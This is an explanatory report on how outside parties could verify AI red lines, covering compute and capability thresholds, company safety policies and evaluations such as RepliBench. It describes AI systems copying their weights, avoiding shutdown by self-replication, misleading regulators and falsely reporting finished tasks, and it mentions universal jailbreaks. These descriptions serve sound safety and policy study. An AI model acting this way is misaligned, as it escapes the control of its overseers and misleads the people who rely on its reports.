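# Verifying AI red lines: how outside parties can check prohibitions on dangerous capabilities

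## What an AI red line is and what it means to verify one

An AI red line is a prohibition that applies whatever the benefits of crossing it. It may forbid AI systems from having certain abilities or acting in certain ways, or forbid people from building or using AI in certain ways. Proposed red lines include bans on systems that can copy themselves without permission and on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Verification means gathering evidence on whether another party is keeping a commitment. The verifier is an outside party, which may be an auditor, a regulator, an international body or another state.

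People who ask for red lines usually ask for verification too. A company or government may gain a lot by crossing a red line and can do so on servers that no outsider sees, so its promise alone gives little assurance to a rival that has made the same promise.

### Four kinds of prohibition

Most writers divide red lines into two kinds. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, to which the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other members of its AI council contributed, separates unacceptable uses (things people do with AI) from unacceptable behaviours (things a system must not do even when a user asks). An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, applies the same distinction to surveillance. A ban on the use forbids anyone to deploy a system to watch a street but leaves the system able to do so, whereas a ban on the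 behaviour requires a system that will not track the neighbours even if its owner tells it to.

A verifier needs more than two categories of red line. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, the main campaign for an international agreement, explains "AI behaviors" as "what the AI systems can do", which combines ability and conduct. A model may be able to do something and never do it. One successful laboratory demonstration shows that the ability exists, while a claim about conduct covers every situation the model will ever encounter. Some proposals concern neither ability nor conduct. In December 2025 The Future Society, a non-profit that helps to run the campaign, brought together 76 experts from 16 countries in London. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records that some of them wanted an outright ban on systems that update themselves in real time. Such a ban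 would restrict how developers build a system, regardless of what the system can do.

| Kind of red line | Example | Where a verifier would look |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Carrying out a damaging cyberattack without human help | Tests of the model |
| Behaviour | Claiming to be a human being | Tests, and records of what the model did in service |
| Human use | Social scoring of citizens | The conduct of the organisation that deploys the system |
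| Development activity | Letting a model update itself in real time | The developer's code, logs, staff and data centres |

Red lines about the same worry, such as self-replication, can belong in different rows depending on their wording. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings of leading AI scientists, including Chinese and American ones. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the scientists wrote that no AI system "should be able to" copy itself without human approval and assistance, which is a line on capability. In the World Economic Forum's version, systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves", so a model could have the ability and never break the rule. The Global Call's example would prohibit the "development and deployment" of systems capable of replicating, so a developer would break it by building such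 a system, even if nobody ever ran it outside the laboratory.

### Training, compute and the need to test

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a program uses to turn an input into an output. Training begins with random weights. The program predicts the next fragment of a text, and a training procedure compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This repeats over trillions of fragments. Developers then usually train the model further on human judgements and on tasks with answers they can check. The finished weights are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model on new inputs.

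Compute is the computing work used to train or run a model, and engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single sums or multiplications. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations per weight per fragment of text. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion fragments of training text therefore takes

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{13} = 6 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP},$$

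which would keep 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors busy for two or three weeks. Producing one fragment of output takes only about two operations per weight. Training on this scale needs a large building full of chips, and running the result needs far less, which is why some proposed treaties put their limits on training.

Training does not produce a list of what a model can do. Its capabilities are also harder to predict than those of a uranium centrifuge, where an engineer can use the drawings to calculate roughly how much it will enrich. Engineers can use a model's design, training data and compute to forecast fairly well how accurately it will predict text, but not whether it will be of real use to a novice chemist. Researchers can interpret parts of a network's inner workings, but not yet well enough to list its skills, so developers find out what a model can do by setting it tasks.

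An AI developer can cross a red line on capability without knowing it, so it can sincerely make a false declaration of compliance. In most arms control, by contrast, the inspected party knows whether it is cheating.

### The verification cycle

Verification is easiest to think of as a cycle with five steps. Suppose several countries agree that nobody may train a model with more than a certain amount of compute without giving notice.

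1. The parties write a rule, in terms that two honest observers would apply in the same way. Here they must settle the limit and how to count towards it.
2. Each party makes a declaration of the facts that bear on the rule, such as which data centres it has and which large models it has trained.
3. The verifier gathers evidence. It may read logs, interview staff, count chips or test the models themselves.
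4. Somebody with the authority to do so reaches a judgement: the party complied, or it broke the rule, or the evidence does not settle the matter.
5. A response follows. It can be anything from a request for more documents to a fine, a halt to the training run or sanctions.

Then the cycle starts again, often with a rule that the parties have reworded because the last round exposed a gap in it.

The third step involves two different tasks. The first is to check that the declaration is correct, for instance that a declared data centre does what its owner claims. The second is to check that it is complete. An accurate declaration can still omit the most important site, and inspecting the declared sites, however carefully, will not reveal the missing one.

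Verification also requires more than a test result. If a laboratory finds a forbidden ability in a model but nobody has the authority to judge the finding or act on it, the cycle has stopped at step three.

### Missed violations, false alarms and late findings

A check can miss a violation or raise a false alarm about a party that kept the rule. A stricter cut-off generally leads to fewer missed violations but more false alarms.

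When violations are rare, even a fairly accurate check can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule covers 100 data centres and two of them break it. The check catches 90 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. On average, the verifier will get 1.8 correct alarms and 4.9 false ones, so nearly three in four accusations will be wrong. Repeating the check helps if its mistakes are independent. It helps much less against a party with a reliable way of hiding violations, because that party passes every time. Adding a different kind of check is usually more useful than repeating the same one.

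The IDAIS scientists put the burden of proof on developers, who must show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. An inconclusive result then counts against the developer, so fewer violations are missed but more harmless systems are kept from release. How many more depends on what counts as convincing. The OECD-hosted essay says developers of today's large language models probably cannot prove compliance, because nobody can trace why the models produce what they do and users keep finding ways around the safeguards. It concludes that developers should go back and design systems that permit such proof. This position is coherent as engineering ethics, but read literally it would keep most current language models off the market, and governments seem unlikely to adopt it in that form soon.

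A correct finding can also come too late. For a check to prevent harm, and not merely to assign blame for it,

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{respond}} < t_{\text{harm}},$$

where each term is a length of time: from the violation to its detection, from detection to an effective response, and from the violation to the harm. With social scoring the harm builds up over months or years, and a late finding still protects the next victims. With a dangerous capability the window may close once the weights leave the developer's hands, since copying a file is quick and nobody can recall the copies. The World Economic Forum's contributors draw a similar distinction. Penalties after the fact are the normal way to govern human uses, they argue, whereas rules on a system's behaviour may need requirements that apply before deployment. Even that can be late if the developer has been running the model internally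 for months, and some of the London experts worried that abilities could grow faster than anyone could prepare the safety arguments that regulators in aviation or energy expect.

### Checking a company and checking a state

An auditor who checks a company works within a legal system that has authority over both of them. The government can demand documents, question employees, fine the company or shut down a product, and a court can settle disputes. That authority remains even if the auditor lacks access or skill, or depends on the company for future work.

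No higher authority oversees an agreement between two states. The inspecting state sees roughly what the host agrees to show, plus whatever its own intelligence services can find, and it has to allow for the host's whole government helping to hide violations. The host has to consider that the inspectors may be spies, since AI weights and chip designs are well worth stealing. If the evidence points to a violation, the injured side can complain, impose sanctions or leave the agreement.

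Most proposals combine the two relationships. The Global Call's organisers suggest a treaty, national regulators that license and audit developers under it, and an international technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would check systems "from any company or country". The national regulator is the weak point, because a government that sees its leading AI company as a strategic asset may not want to find it in violation. The London participants expected governments and companies to claim national-security exemptions for this reason.

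### Where the demand came from

Discussions of AI red lines usually start with the IDAIS statement of March 2024. Its signatories recalled that scientists and governments had cooperated to avert nuclear war during the Cold War, and they proposed five initial red lines for AI. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and assistance. None should unduly increase its own power and influence, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious losses. The fifth line is that no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four. This line protects verification, because a model that could hide its abilities from a regulator would make tests for the other four unreliable.

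The scientists also outlined most of a verification cycle. Governments would register models and training runs above set thresholds, international auditors would judge whether each country's rules met a common standard, and access to global markets would depend on the result. The scientists did not give numerical definitions of "unduly", "substantially" or "serious".

The Global Call followed on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly's 80th session. It urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, "ensuring they are operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations backed it at the launch, and by July 2026 the campaign counted over 300 people and 90 organisations. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao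 of Tsinghua University, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once ran the body that verifies the ban on chemical weapons. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security signed as individuals. Neither company signed, but the Chinese developer Z.ai did.

That breadth was possible partly because the Call commits its signatories to little. The organisers say the campaign does not endorse any specific red line and leave the definitions to "scientific-diplomatic dialogues". Their examples range from nuclear command to children's safety, and several depend on phrases such as "meaningful human control" that two governments could interpret quite differently. The Call does not specify who would verify compliance, what access they would have, or what would happen to a violator. Several AI companies have written thresholds into their own safety policies, but the organisers note that these would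 need harmonising and strengthening.

### What has become of the 2026 deadline

By late November 2026, governments had not announced the kind of agreement the Call demanded. The organisers had also named two lesser outcomes for the same date: a General Assembly resolution welcoming red lines and inviting negotiations, or a joint ministerial statement in which willing states launch treaty talks.

Volker Türk (2026), the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, took up the language of red lines in *HRC63*, his speech of 7 September to the UN Human Rights Council. He asked the countries that host AI, and those in its supply chains, to "come together around agreed red lines", then called for "independent verification". He considered AI too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. He has no power to bind states, and he did not propose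 a mechanism.

Two weeks later the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its main request, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), is that UN members "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and "enable verification". Exploring an institution falls short of launching negotiations. According to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 political leaders endorsed the call, but it is not binding and sets no technical thresholds. Britain, France, the United States and China were not on the list at that point, although the US and Chinese presidents had discussed AI guardrails at their own summit earlier in the year.

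On 9 November, the French president got governments and seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to endorse a text in support of independent assessments and better incident reporting. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French communiqué included no timetable or sanctions.

The talks on autonomous weapons are a less encouraging comparison, because states have had years to discuss one fairly specific red line and still have no accord. A UN conference in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to work on a possible accord until 2028, according to an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted negotiations on a binding deal to begin in 2026. The forum decides by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement.

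Two days later Guterres spoke at an AI safety summit in Barbados. The Times of Israel, in *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), quoted him asking states to develop a "principles-based multilateral framework" with "independent and credible oversight" within the next year. He probably would not have asked for this if states had been weeks from signing an agreement on red lines, and principles are looser than prohibitions. His request moves the date to late 2027, after his term ends at the close of 2026.

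## Turning a prohibition into a claim that can be checked

Even if governments had met the 2026 deadline with a ban on AI systems that replicate themselves or help people make chemical weapons, an inspector would not know from its text which models to test, how to test them, or what result would count as a breach.

To turn a prohibition into a test, the parties have to make six choices. They name the harm they want to prevent and describe a threat scenario, a specific account of who causes the harm and how. They identify the capability the scenario requires and choose a measurable indicator of it. Then they set a threshold on the indicator and add a safety margin, because measurements are imperfect and models keep improving. The table shows these choices for both bans, with invented numbers.

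| Step | "No AI may replicate itself" | "No chemical-weapons uplift" |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Copies run where nobody can switch them off | An attack with mass casualties |
| Threat scenario | A model copies its weights to outside servers and keeps itself running there | A science graduate with no weapons experience uses the model as an adviser |
| Capability | Completing every stage without human help | Advising about as well as a human expert |
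| Indicator | Share of runs on a sealed test network that end with a working copy | Gap in success between people with and without the model, on a harmless stand-in task |
| Threshold | 1 run in 100 | 10 percentage points |
| Margin of safety | Act once the model completes all stages but one | Act at 5 percentage points |

Real negotiators would argue over every cell. Mistakes near the top of the table are the worst because careful measurement further down cannot fix them. If the most likely attacker is a state weapons programme, for example, even a flawless trial with science graduates would not measure how much the model helps that attacker. The choice of harm also determines the number of red lines. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) considered only threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance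 of causing more than $10 billion, and identified six capabilities.

### Four readings of "no AI may replicate itself"

Supporters of red lines often pick self-replication as the easy case. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* contrasts it with "power-seeking", which could cover a persuasive answer or a request for more computing time, whereas replication involves identifiable actions and outcomes. The essay recommends defining what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly unacceptable, then narrowing the grey area between them case by case. For self-replication, it is clearly acceptable for an engineer to back up the weights, and clearly unacceptable for a model to rent a server and start itself there against its operator's wishes. The grey area includes agents (models that act through software tools) that start further copies of themselves to share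 out a job the user approved in general terms.

Even with the grey area settled, the ban has at least four meanings, and each sends the verifier somewhere different.

To check a claim that the model cannot perform a prohibited task, the verifier needs the model, a sealed network and testers who try hard to make it succeed. If the testers make little effort, the model's failure is weak evidence that it lacks the capability.

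*The model never attempts it.* Here the verifier has to watch conduct, in tests and in records of real use. If a model makes no attempt in $n$ independent runs, its true rate of attempts could still, at 95 per cent confidence, be as high as roughly

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Ten thousand clean runs are therefore compatible with 3 attempts per 10,000 tasks, or 300 a day for a model that performs a million tasks daily. This estimate also assumes the test runs resemble real use, which a verifier would struggle to show.

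*Nobody gives the model the means.* The verifier inspects permissions, network connections, spending limits and which people and programs can read the weights file. An ordinary security auditor knows how to check these. But developers now sell agents that browse the web and run code, so a ban on giving a model online access would outlaw those products. A ban on letting a model read its own weights is more realistic, though it fails if somebody else steals the weights.

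*Nobody trains a model beyond a set size.* The verifier counts the computing work used in training and doesn't need to examine the model. This is the most objective of the four measurements but the least informative about replication, because a small model might be able to replicate and a large one might be secured well enough to prevent it.

A treaty could combine several of these, but it has to specify which ones. Otherwise a developer could truthfully report that its model has never tried to replicate itself, while a rival state truthfully reports that the model can.

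### What "no chemical-weapons uplift" leaves open

Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with other available help. Read literally, a ban on any uplift would cover every model that can teach chemistry. The parties therefore have to specify whom the model must not help, by how much, and compared with what other help.

The choice of user determines whom the verifier recruits. The verifier can easily find science graduates, but not experienced staff of a second-rank state programme. Karnofsky does point to a precedent, however, in the Nth Country Experiment, in which the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.

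The verifier also observes a control group that works without the model. If its members have textbooks and web search, the trial measures what AI adds to those resources. If they may also use last year's models, it measures only what the newest model adds, which can hide a large total increase. A rule that no model may raise success by more than 5 points over the best one already available would allow five successive models to add 4 points each, for a total of 20. Comparing every model against the tools available on a fixed date closes this gap, but those conditions get harder to recreate every year, partly because search engines now include AI answers.

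The size of the effect needs a unit as well as a number. If 2 per cent of the control group succeed and 6 per cent of those with the model do, the success rate has risen by four percentage points, but it has also tripled. To detect such a difference reliably (with the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power), the verifier would need about 375 people in each group, which is very large for a laboratory study. A pass mark is of little use if no affordable trial can show whether it has been met. Karnofsky's ideal experiment would test both whether novices with the model succeed reasonably often and whether they beat the control group. He accepts that nobody can run it in full, since it would mean producing and releasing a weapon, so any real trial has to use safe tasks of similar difficulty.

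The rule must also specify whether the test applies to the model as sold, with its refusals and filters, or with those removed. An earlier Carnegie Endowment primer by the same author notes that anyone who has the weights may be able to undo a model's training to refuse. A verifier who tests only the model as sold is therefore checking its safeguards, and learns little about what the model could do for someone who stole the weights.

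### The thresholds companies have written

AI companies have gone further than governments in writing specifications, mostly as if-then commitments. In the Carnegie formulation, the developer promises that if a model has capability X (the tripwire), protections Y must be in place, and that it will delay if they are not. An if-then commitment is weaker than a red line because it lets the developer build the dangerous capability if the protections are good enough. It also gives the verifier two claims to check, one about the model and one about the protections.

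OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI defines High capability as one that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and Critical as one that could open "unprecedented new pathways". Each area has its own wording for these levels. For self-improvement, a model is High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer", according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical analysis of the update. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules.

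Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary, describes CB-1 as the production of known weapons, and CB-2 concerns new ones. The full definitions are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The table gives its level for helping amateurs with biological threats as Karnofsky quoted it from the 2024 framework.

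| Threshold | Whom the model helps | Compared with | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High (general definition) | Not stated | Existing pathways to harm | "Amplify" |
| OpenAI Critical (general definition) | Not stated | Existing pathways to harm | "Unprecedented" |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with, say, an undergraduate science degree | Not stated | "Significantly help" |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | The best AI models of 2023 | Replaces one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |
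| Google DeepMind (2024), biological | A non-expert | "Other means" | "Significantly enabling" |

Anthropic's CB-2 is the most precise threshold. Anthropic describes the user, gives a date for the comparison, and defines the harm as events with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. DeepMind's "other means" has the moving-baseline problem, since other means include other companies' models. But even CB-2 lacks an indicator and a pass mark. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

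That is deliberate. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped using prespecified tests and began requiring an argument that a model is far enough from each threshold, on the grounds that such tests may miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warrants. This is a sensible way for a company to manage its own risk, but it makes outside checks harder because the verifier has to judge an argument instead of reading a test score.

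Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a firm threshold for self-replication, which is supposedly the easy case. Anthropic had one in 2023, but its October 2024 revision turned it into a "checkpoint" that prompted more testing, because the company no longer believed that the level of ability it first had in mind called for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's July 2026 thresholds do not include self-replication. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists autonomous replication as a research focus, in a group that The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes as poorly understood or lacking adequate tests. Both companies have had difficulty saying at what level replication becomes dangerous, even though it may be easy to define.

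### Who decides, and who can move the line

At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's assessment of its models is adequate and what it means for training and release. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve. Outside reviewers can publish their disagreement but cannot overrule the company. The Decoder reports that at OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and management decides.

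OpenAI made such a decision in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. OpenAI deserves credit for its speed and openness. But it wrote the threshold, ran the evaluations and interpreted the results itself, so outsiders could not check its conclusion.

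In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) object to this arrangement. They point out that food and drug makers are not allowed to be the sole judges of their own products' safety, and they want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds as well as check them.

The party that sets a red line can also change it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record what changed. Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

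Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, confirms that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put those measures in place in time. The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when a rewrite moved the thresholds into a set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. The company still promises to delay in some cases, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

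When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) said that capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a single company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. It also argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. That argument has some force, and a company that expects to break a promise does better to say so beforehand.

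The change matters a great deal to a verifier, though. Under the old text, an auditor who found that a model had crossed a threshold without the required protections had found a violation. Now the same auditor might find only that Anthropic had not followed its own advice. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is in the lead is even harder to audit, because it depends on what competitors are about to build. But Anthropic now has to publish a risk report every three to six months and discuss in it whether it believes its models have crossed the thresholds, which gives outsiders more evidence.

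### Do red lines just keep moving?

Critics of red lines, many of whom are worried about AI, think this history was predictable. They argue that capability rises in small steps, so there is never a point when everyone agrees that a model has crossed the line. The developer releases the model, and a stronger one is on sale before people settle whether the first one crossed it.

Anthropic's experience supports much of this. It reports that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these results don't show that the risk is high either. It also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished. Anthropic had a similar problem with research automation. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote on its page of policy updates that Claude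 Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research automation threshold, but that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Precise numbers have not prevented this. One of Anthropic's tests for automated AI research is whether progress has doubled in speed, so that one year brings as much as two years would have before. If a normal year multiplies effective compute (computing work adjusted for better algorithms) by $g$, a doubled year multiplies it by $g^2$. In Anthropic's own illustration,

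$$g = 3 \times 3 = 9, \qquad g^2 = 81,$$

with one factor of three from more computing work and one from better algorithms. In April 2026 the company had to explain that it meant the progress of AI overall and not the productivity of its researchers. In July it revised the threshold again, to settle what happens if AI greatly speeds up research while other factors slow it down and the overall pace stays flat. Anthropic decided that this would not count. The new reading is easier to observe, because nobody can measure how fast research would have gone without AI. It also excuses a situation that the earlier wording might have caught.

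Some changes are harder to interpret. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of people its stricter security standard had to stop from stealing model weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 with that standard in force. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger came from many users getting around the safeguards, and that a few employees able to steal the weights would add little to it. This may well be right, but because the change came so close to the launch, an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic was correcting the standard or making it easier to meet. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records a similar case from May 2026. Anthropic called its new CB-2 wording a clarification, although the old text was about assisting moderately resourced, expert-backed teams and the new text is about replacing a world-leading specialist.

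Defenders of red lines have two replies. The first is to set the threshold well below the dangerous level, so that precautions are already in place while people argue about exactly where that level is. Newman and colleagues ask for such margins, and Google has used one. In March 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview reached Google's early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, and the company said it had sped up its protective work because a later version might reach the critical level within months.

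Karnofsky adds a way to anchor the cheaper tests. He proposes defining a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Every quick test should then be something a model must be able to pass if it is to pass the limit eval:

$$\text{dangerous} \Rightarrow \text{passes limit eval} \Rightarrow \text{passes quick test}.$$

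A model that fails the quick test despite its best effort is probably not dangerous, but a pass is inconclusive, so the verifier moves on to a harder test. This explains Anthropic's difficulty with biology, where models passed the quick tests before the slow ones could be completed. If a model passes even the limit eval, Karnofsky would have everyone assume that the danger may well be real, since no better test is left.

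Nobody knows how wide the margin should be. Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold buffer in scale. The company dropped that figure in 2024, after finding that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish it, and said the science was not mature enough to predict the right size. A wide margin also catches harmless models, which is tolerable under an if-then commitment. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards, at reasonable cost, when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold. The same caution under an outright ban would force the developer to give up the whole model, so the tripwire defence works better for graded duties than for prohibitions.

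The other reply is that definitions should change as knowledge improves, provided the right people change them. A treaty could state the prohibition in general terms and let a technical body revise the tests and thresholds. The critics' examples mostly concern companies that amend their own rules while competing to release models, and an independent body would at least remove that conflict of interest. It could also refuse to apply a new definition to a model already under examination. But capability would still rise gradually, and member states would pressure the body whenever a revision threatened their own developers. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* suggests a more modest remedy. It treats OpenAI's reduction of its four levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical) to the top two as a loss, because the lower levels gave outsiders a scale for tracking a model's approach to danger. A verifier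 with such a scale can report that a model is moving toward a red line before anyone has to declare that it has crossed one.

### The easiest rules to check are the furthest from the harm

Limits on compute are an attractive alternative to capability thresholds because the amount of compute used in training does not depend on how skillfully anyone questions the model. A verifier can also check that amount before training ends, when no dangerous model yet exists.

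A compute limit is only indirectly related to the harm it is meant to prevent. A developer could use the same amount of compute to train a model on chemistry papers or on chess games. The capability that a given amount of compute can produce also changes over time. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's illustration, developers could reach the same capability two years later with a ninth of the compute. A limit meant to keep a particular capability out of reach would have to fall just as fast, and would soon cover many more developers.

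At the other extreme, a rule written directly about harm, such as "no AI may contribute to a chemical attack", prohibits exactly what we want to prevent, but a verifier can confirm a breach only after people have died. Rules on access, capability and conduct fall between the two. Newman and colleagues note that policymakers often choose compute thresholds despite their significant limitations, while companies have mostly preferred capability thresholds. A treaty can use both, with compute determining which models need testing and capability determining which ones are forbidden. Such a treaty would miss any dangerous model whose developer stayed under the compute threshold.

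## How outside testers show that a model has a dangerous capability

A treaty could use compute to select which models to test. Testers would then run capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do a specified dangerous task. Since the real task is too dangerous to try, testers give the model a safe substitute. Most disputes about the results are about how closely the substitute resembles the real task.

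### From a threat to a score

*RepliBench*, a 2025 set of 20 self-replication evaluations from the UK AI Security Institute, is a good example. The institute is a government body that has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems since late 2023.

Its staff first broke the threat into parts by adapting fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an accident and work backwards to everything that would have to go wrong for it to happen. To spread across the internet, a model would have to obtain a copy of its weights, acquire money or computing power, install itself on new machines, and keep running there without coming back under human control. The staff divided each of these steps into smaller tasks until they had some that a tester could set.

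Testers then need a harmless version of each job. The RepliBench tasks run on a sealed network, with imitation cloud companies and payment services wherever possible. In one task the model has to open an account with a cloud company, and in another it has to copy a set of weights to a different server despite security measures of varying strength.

The testers also have to get the model to perform as well as it can, which the field calls elicitation. A model on its own only produces text, so they connect it to software (a scaffold) that runs the commands it writes and returns the results. A better scaffold can improve performance a lot. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes two weeks of work by the institute to improve one model's scaffold for a set of hacking tasks. The success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. To reach 25 per cent success,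 the model needed to process only about 13 per cent as much text as it did with an ordinary scaffold.

Models respond differently to the same request each time, so one attempt settles little. The institute usually repeats every task ten times. It summarised the RepliBench results as pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$,

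$$\text{pass@10} = 1-(1-p)^{10}.$$

The best of the seven models scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 evaluations. A model reaches 50 per cent on pass@10 when $p$, its chance of success on each attempt, is only about 0.07. Pass@10 measures danger fairly if a model can keep trying without penalty, but it exaggerates the danger if the first failed attempt would alert somebody.

Testers should score what happened rather than what the model reported, since some models in RepliBench reported finishing a task when they had done nothing. This is fairly easy on a computer network, where testers can check whether a working copy of the model answers requests on the new machine. Written work is harder to score. When the AI Security Institute asks models for laboratory instructions, other AI models grade the answers out of ten, and a grade below five means that at least one essential part is missing.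 The institute has also had some of the instructions tested in a real laboratory to check the grades.

Testers also need a baseline for a model's score. On the institute's private set of biology questions, people with PhDs or similar experience averaged 38 per cent. By 2025 the best models scored roughly 61 per cent. Whether experts are the right comparison depends on the red line. If it concerns help to novices, a more relevant comparison is between novices using the model and novices using a search engine.

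Finally, the testers report the result. A verifier would want to know the exact version of the model, the scaffold, the number of attempts, whether the safeguards were on, and how often the model refused. The institute publishes much less, mostly aggregate trends, and keeps the details of high-risk tasks secret to prevent misuse. That is reasonable for a body that advises its own government, but a rival government could not repeat the tests and would have to take the results on trust.

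### What each kind of test can establish

Question sets are the easiest tests to run, because a computer can mark hundreds of answers in minutes. A high score is good evidence that the model has the relevant knowledge, but weaker evidence that a person could act on that knowledge, especially a novice who doesn't know what to ask or can't recognise a wrong answer.

In an agent task, the model has to carry out actions, usually by typing commands into a computer. These tasks give the strongest evidence when the dangerous act itself takes place on computers, because the task can then closely resemble the act. In biology, they test only the work that can be done at a desk. For example, the institute asked models to design pieces of DNA and found that they could retrieve the components from online databases but struggled to complete the whole design. Even a perfect design would not have shown that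 anyone could make the DNA work in a laboratory.

In expert red-teaming, specialists attack the model or its safeguards using any method they think will work. The institute has found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting forbidden answers to many kinds of request, in every system it has tested. Finding one took ten minutes of expert time on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. A universal jailbreak shows that the safeguards fail against an expert, but not that the model's answers are correct or that a novice could use them.

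Only a controlled trial measures uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model, give both groups the same task, and compare the results. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. A trial is the slowest and most expensive kind of test, particularly if the task involves laboratory work.

### Has a model crossed the self-replication line?

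In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that AI had crossed the red line on self-replication that the IDAIS scientists had proposed nine months earlier. They tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download: Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, in versions with about 70 billion weights. The researchers gave each model a scaffold, told it to replicate itself as a running instance on the same device, and did not intervene. In ten attempts each, Qwen produced a separate working copy nine times and Llama five. Llama's true success rate is clearly above zero, but with so few attempts it could be anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent.

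The copies did run, but what that shows is disputed. Each model started in the folder that held its own files, on a machine with enough chips for two copies, and with permission to use all of it. A short script could have done the same job. The experiment tested only one of the four capabilities in RepliBench, and in an easy form. Pan and colleagues also described an AI system that avoided shutdown by copying itself, but they had added code that instructed it to do so when the shutdown signal arrived. Their warning that AI systems might "form an AI species" goes far beyond this evidence. *SOCK* (Chavarria, Raizada and colleagues, 2025) later set a stricter standard, under which a model counts as self-replicating only if the copying persists and works in different computing environments.

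The Fudan work gave some reason to doubt the companies' reassurances. Pan and colleagues achieved self-replication with weaker models than those to which OpenAI and Google had given their lowest risk rating for it. Their method was similar to the companies', but their scaffold planned further ahead. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), a follow-up by Fudan researchers, reported that 11 of 32 systems could replicate.

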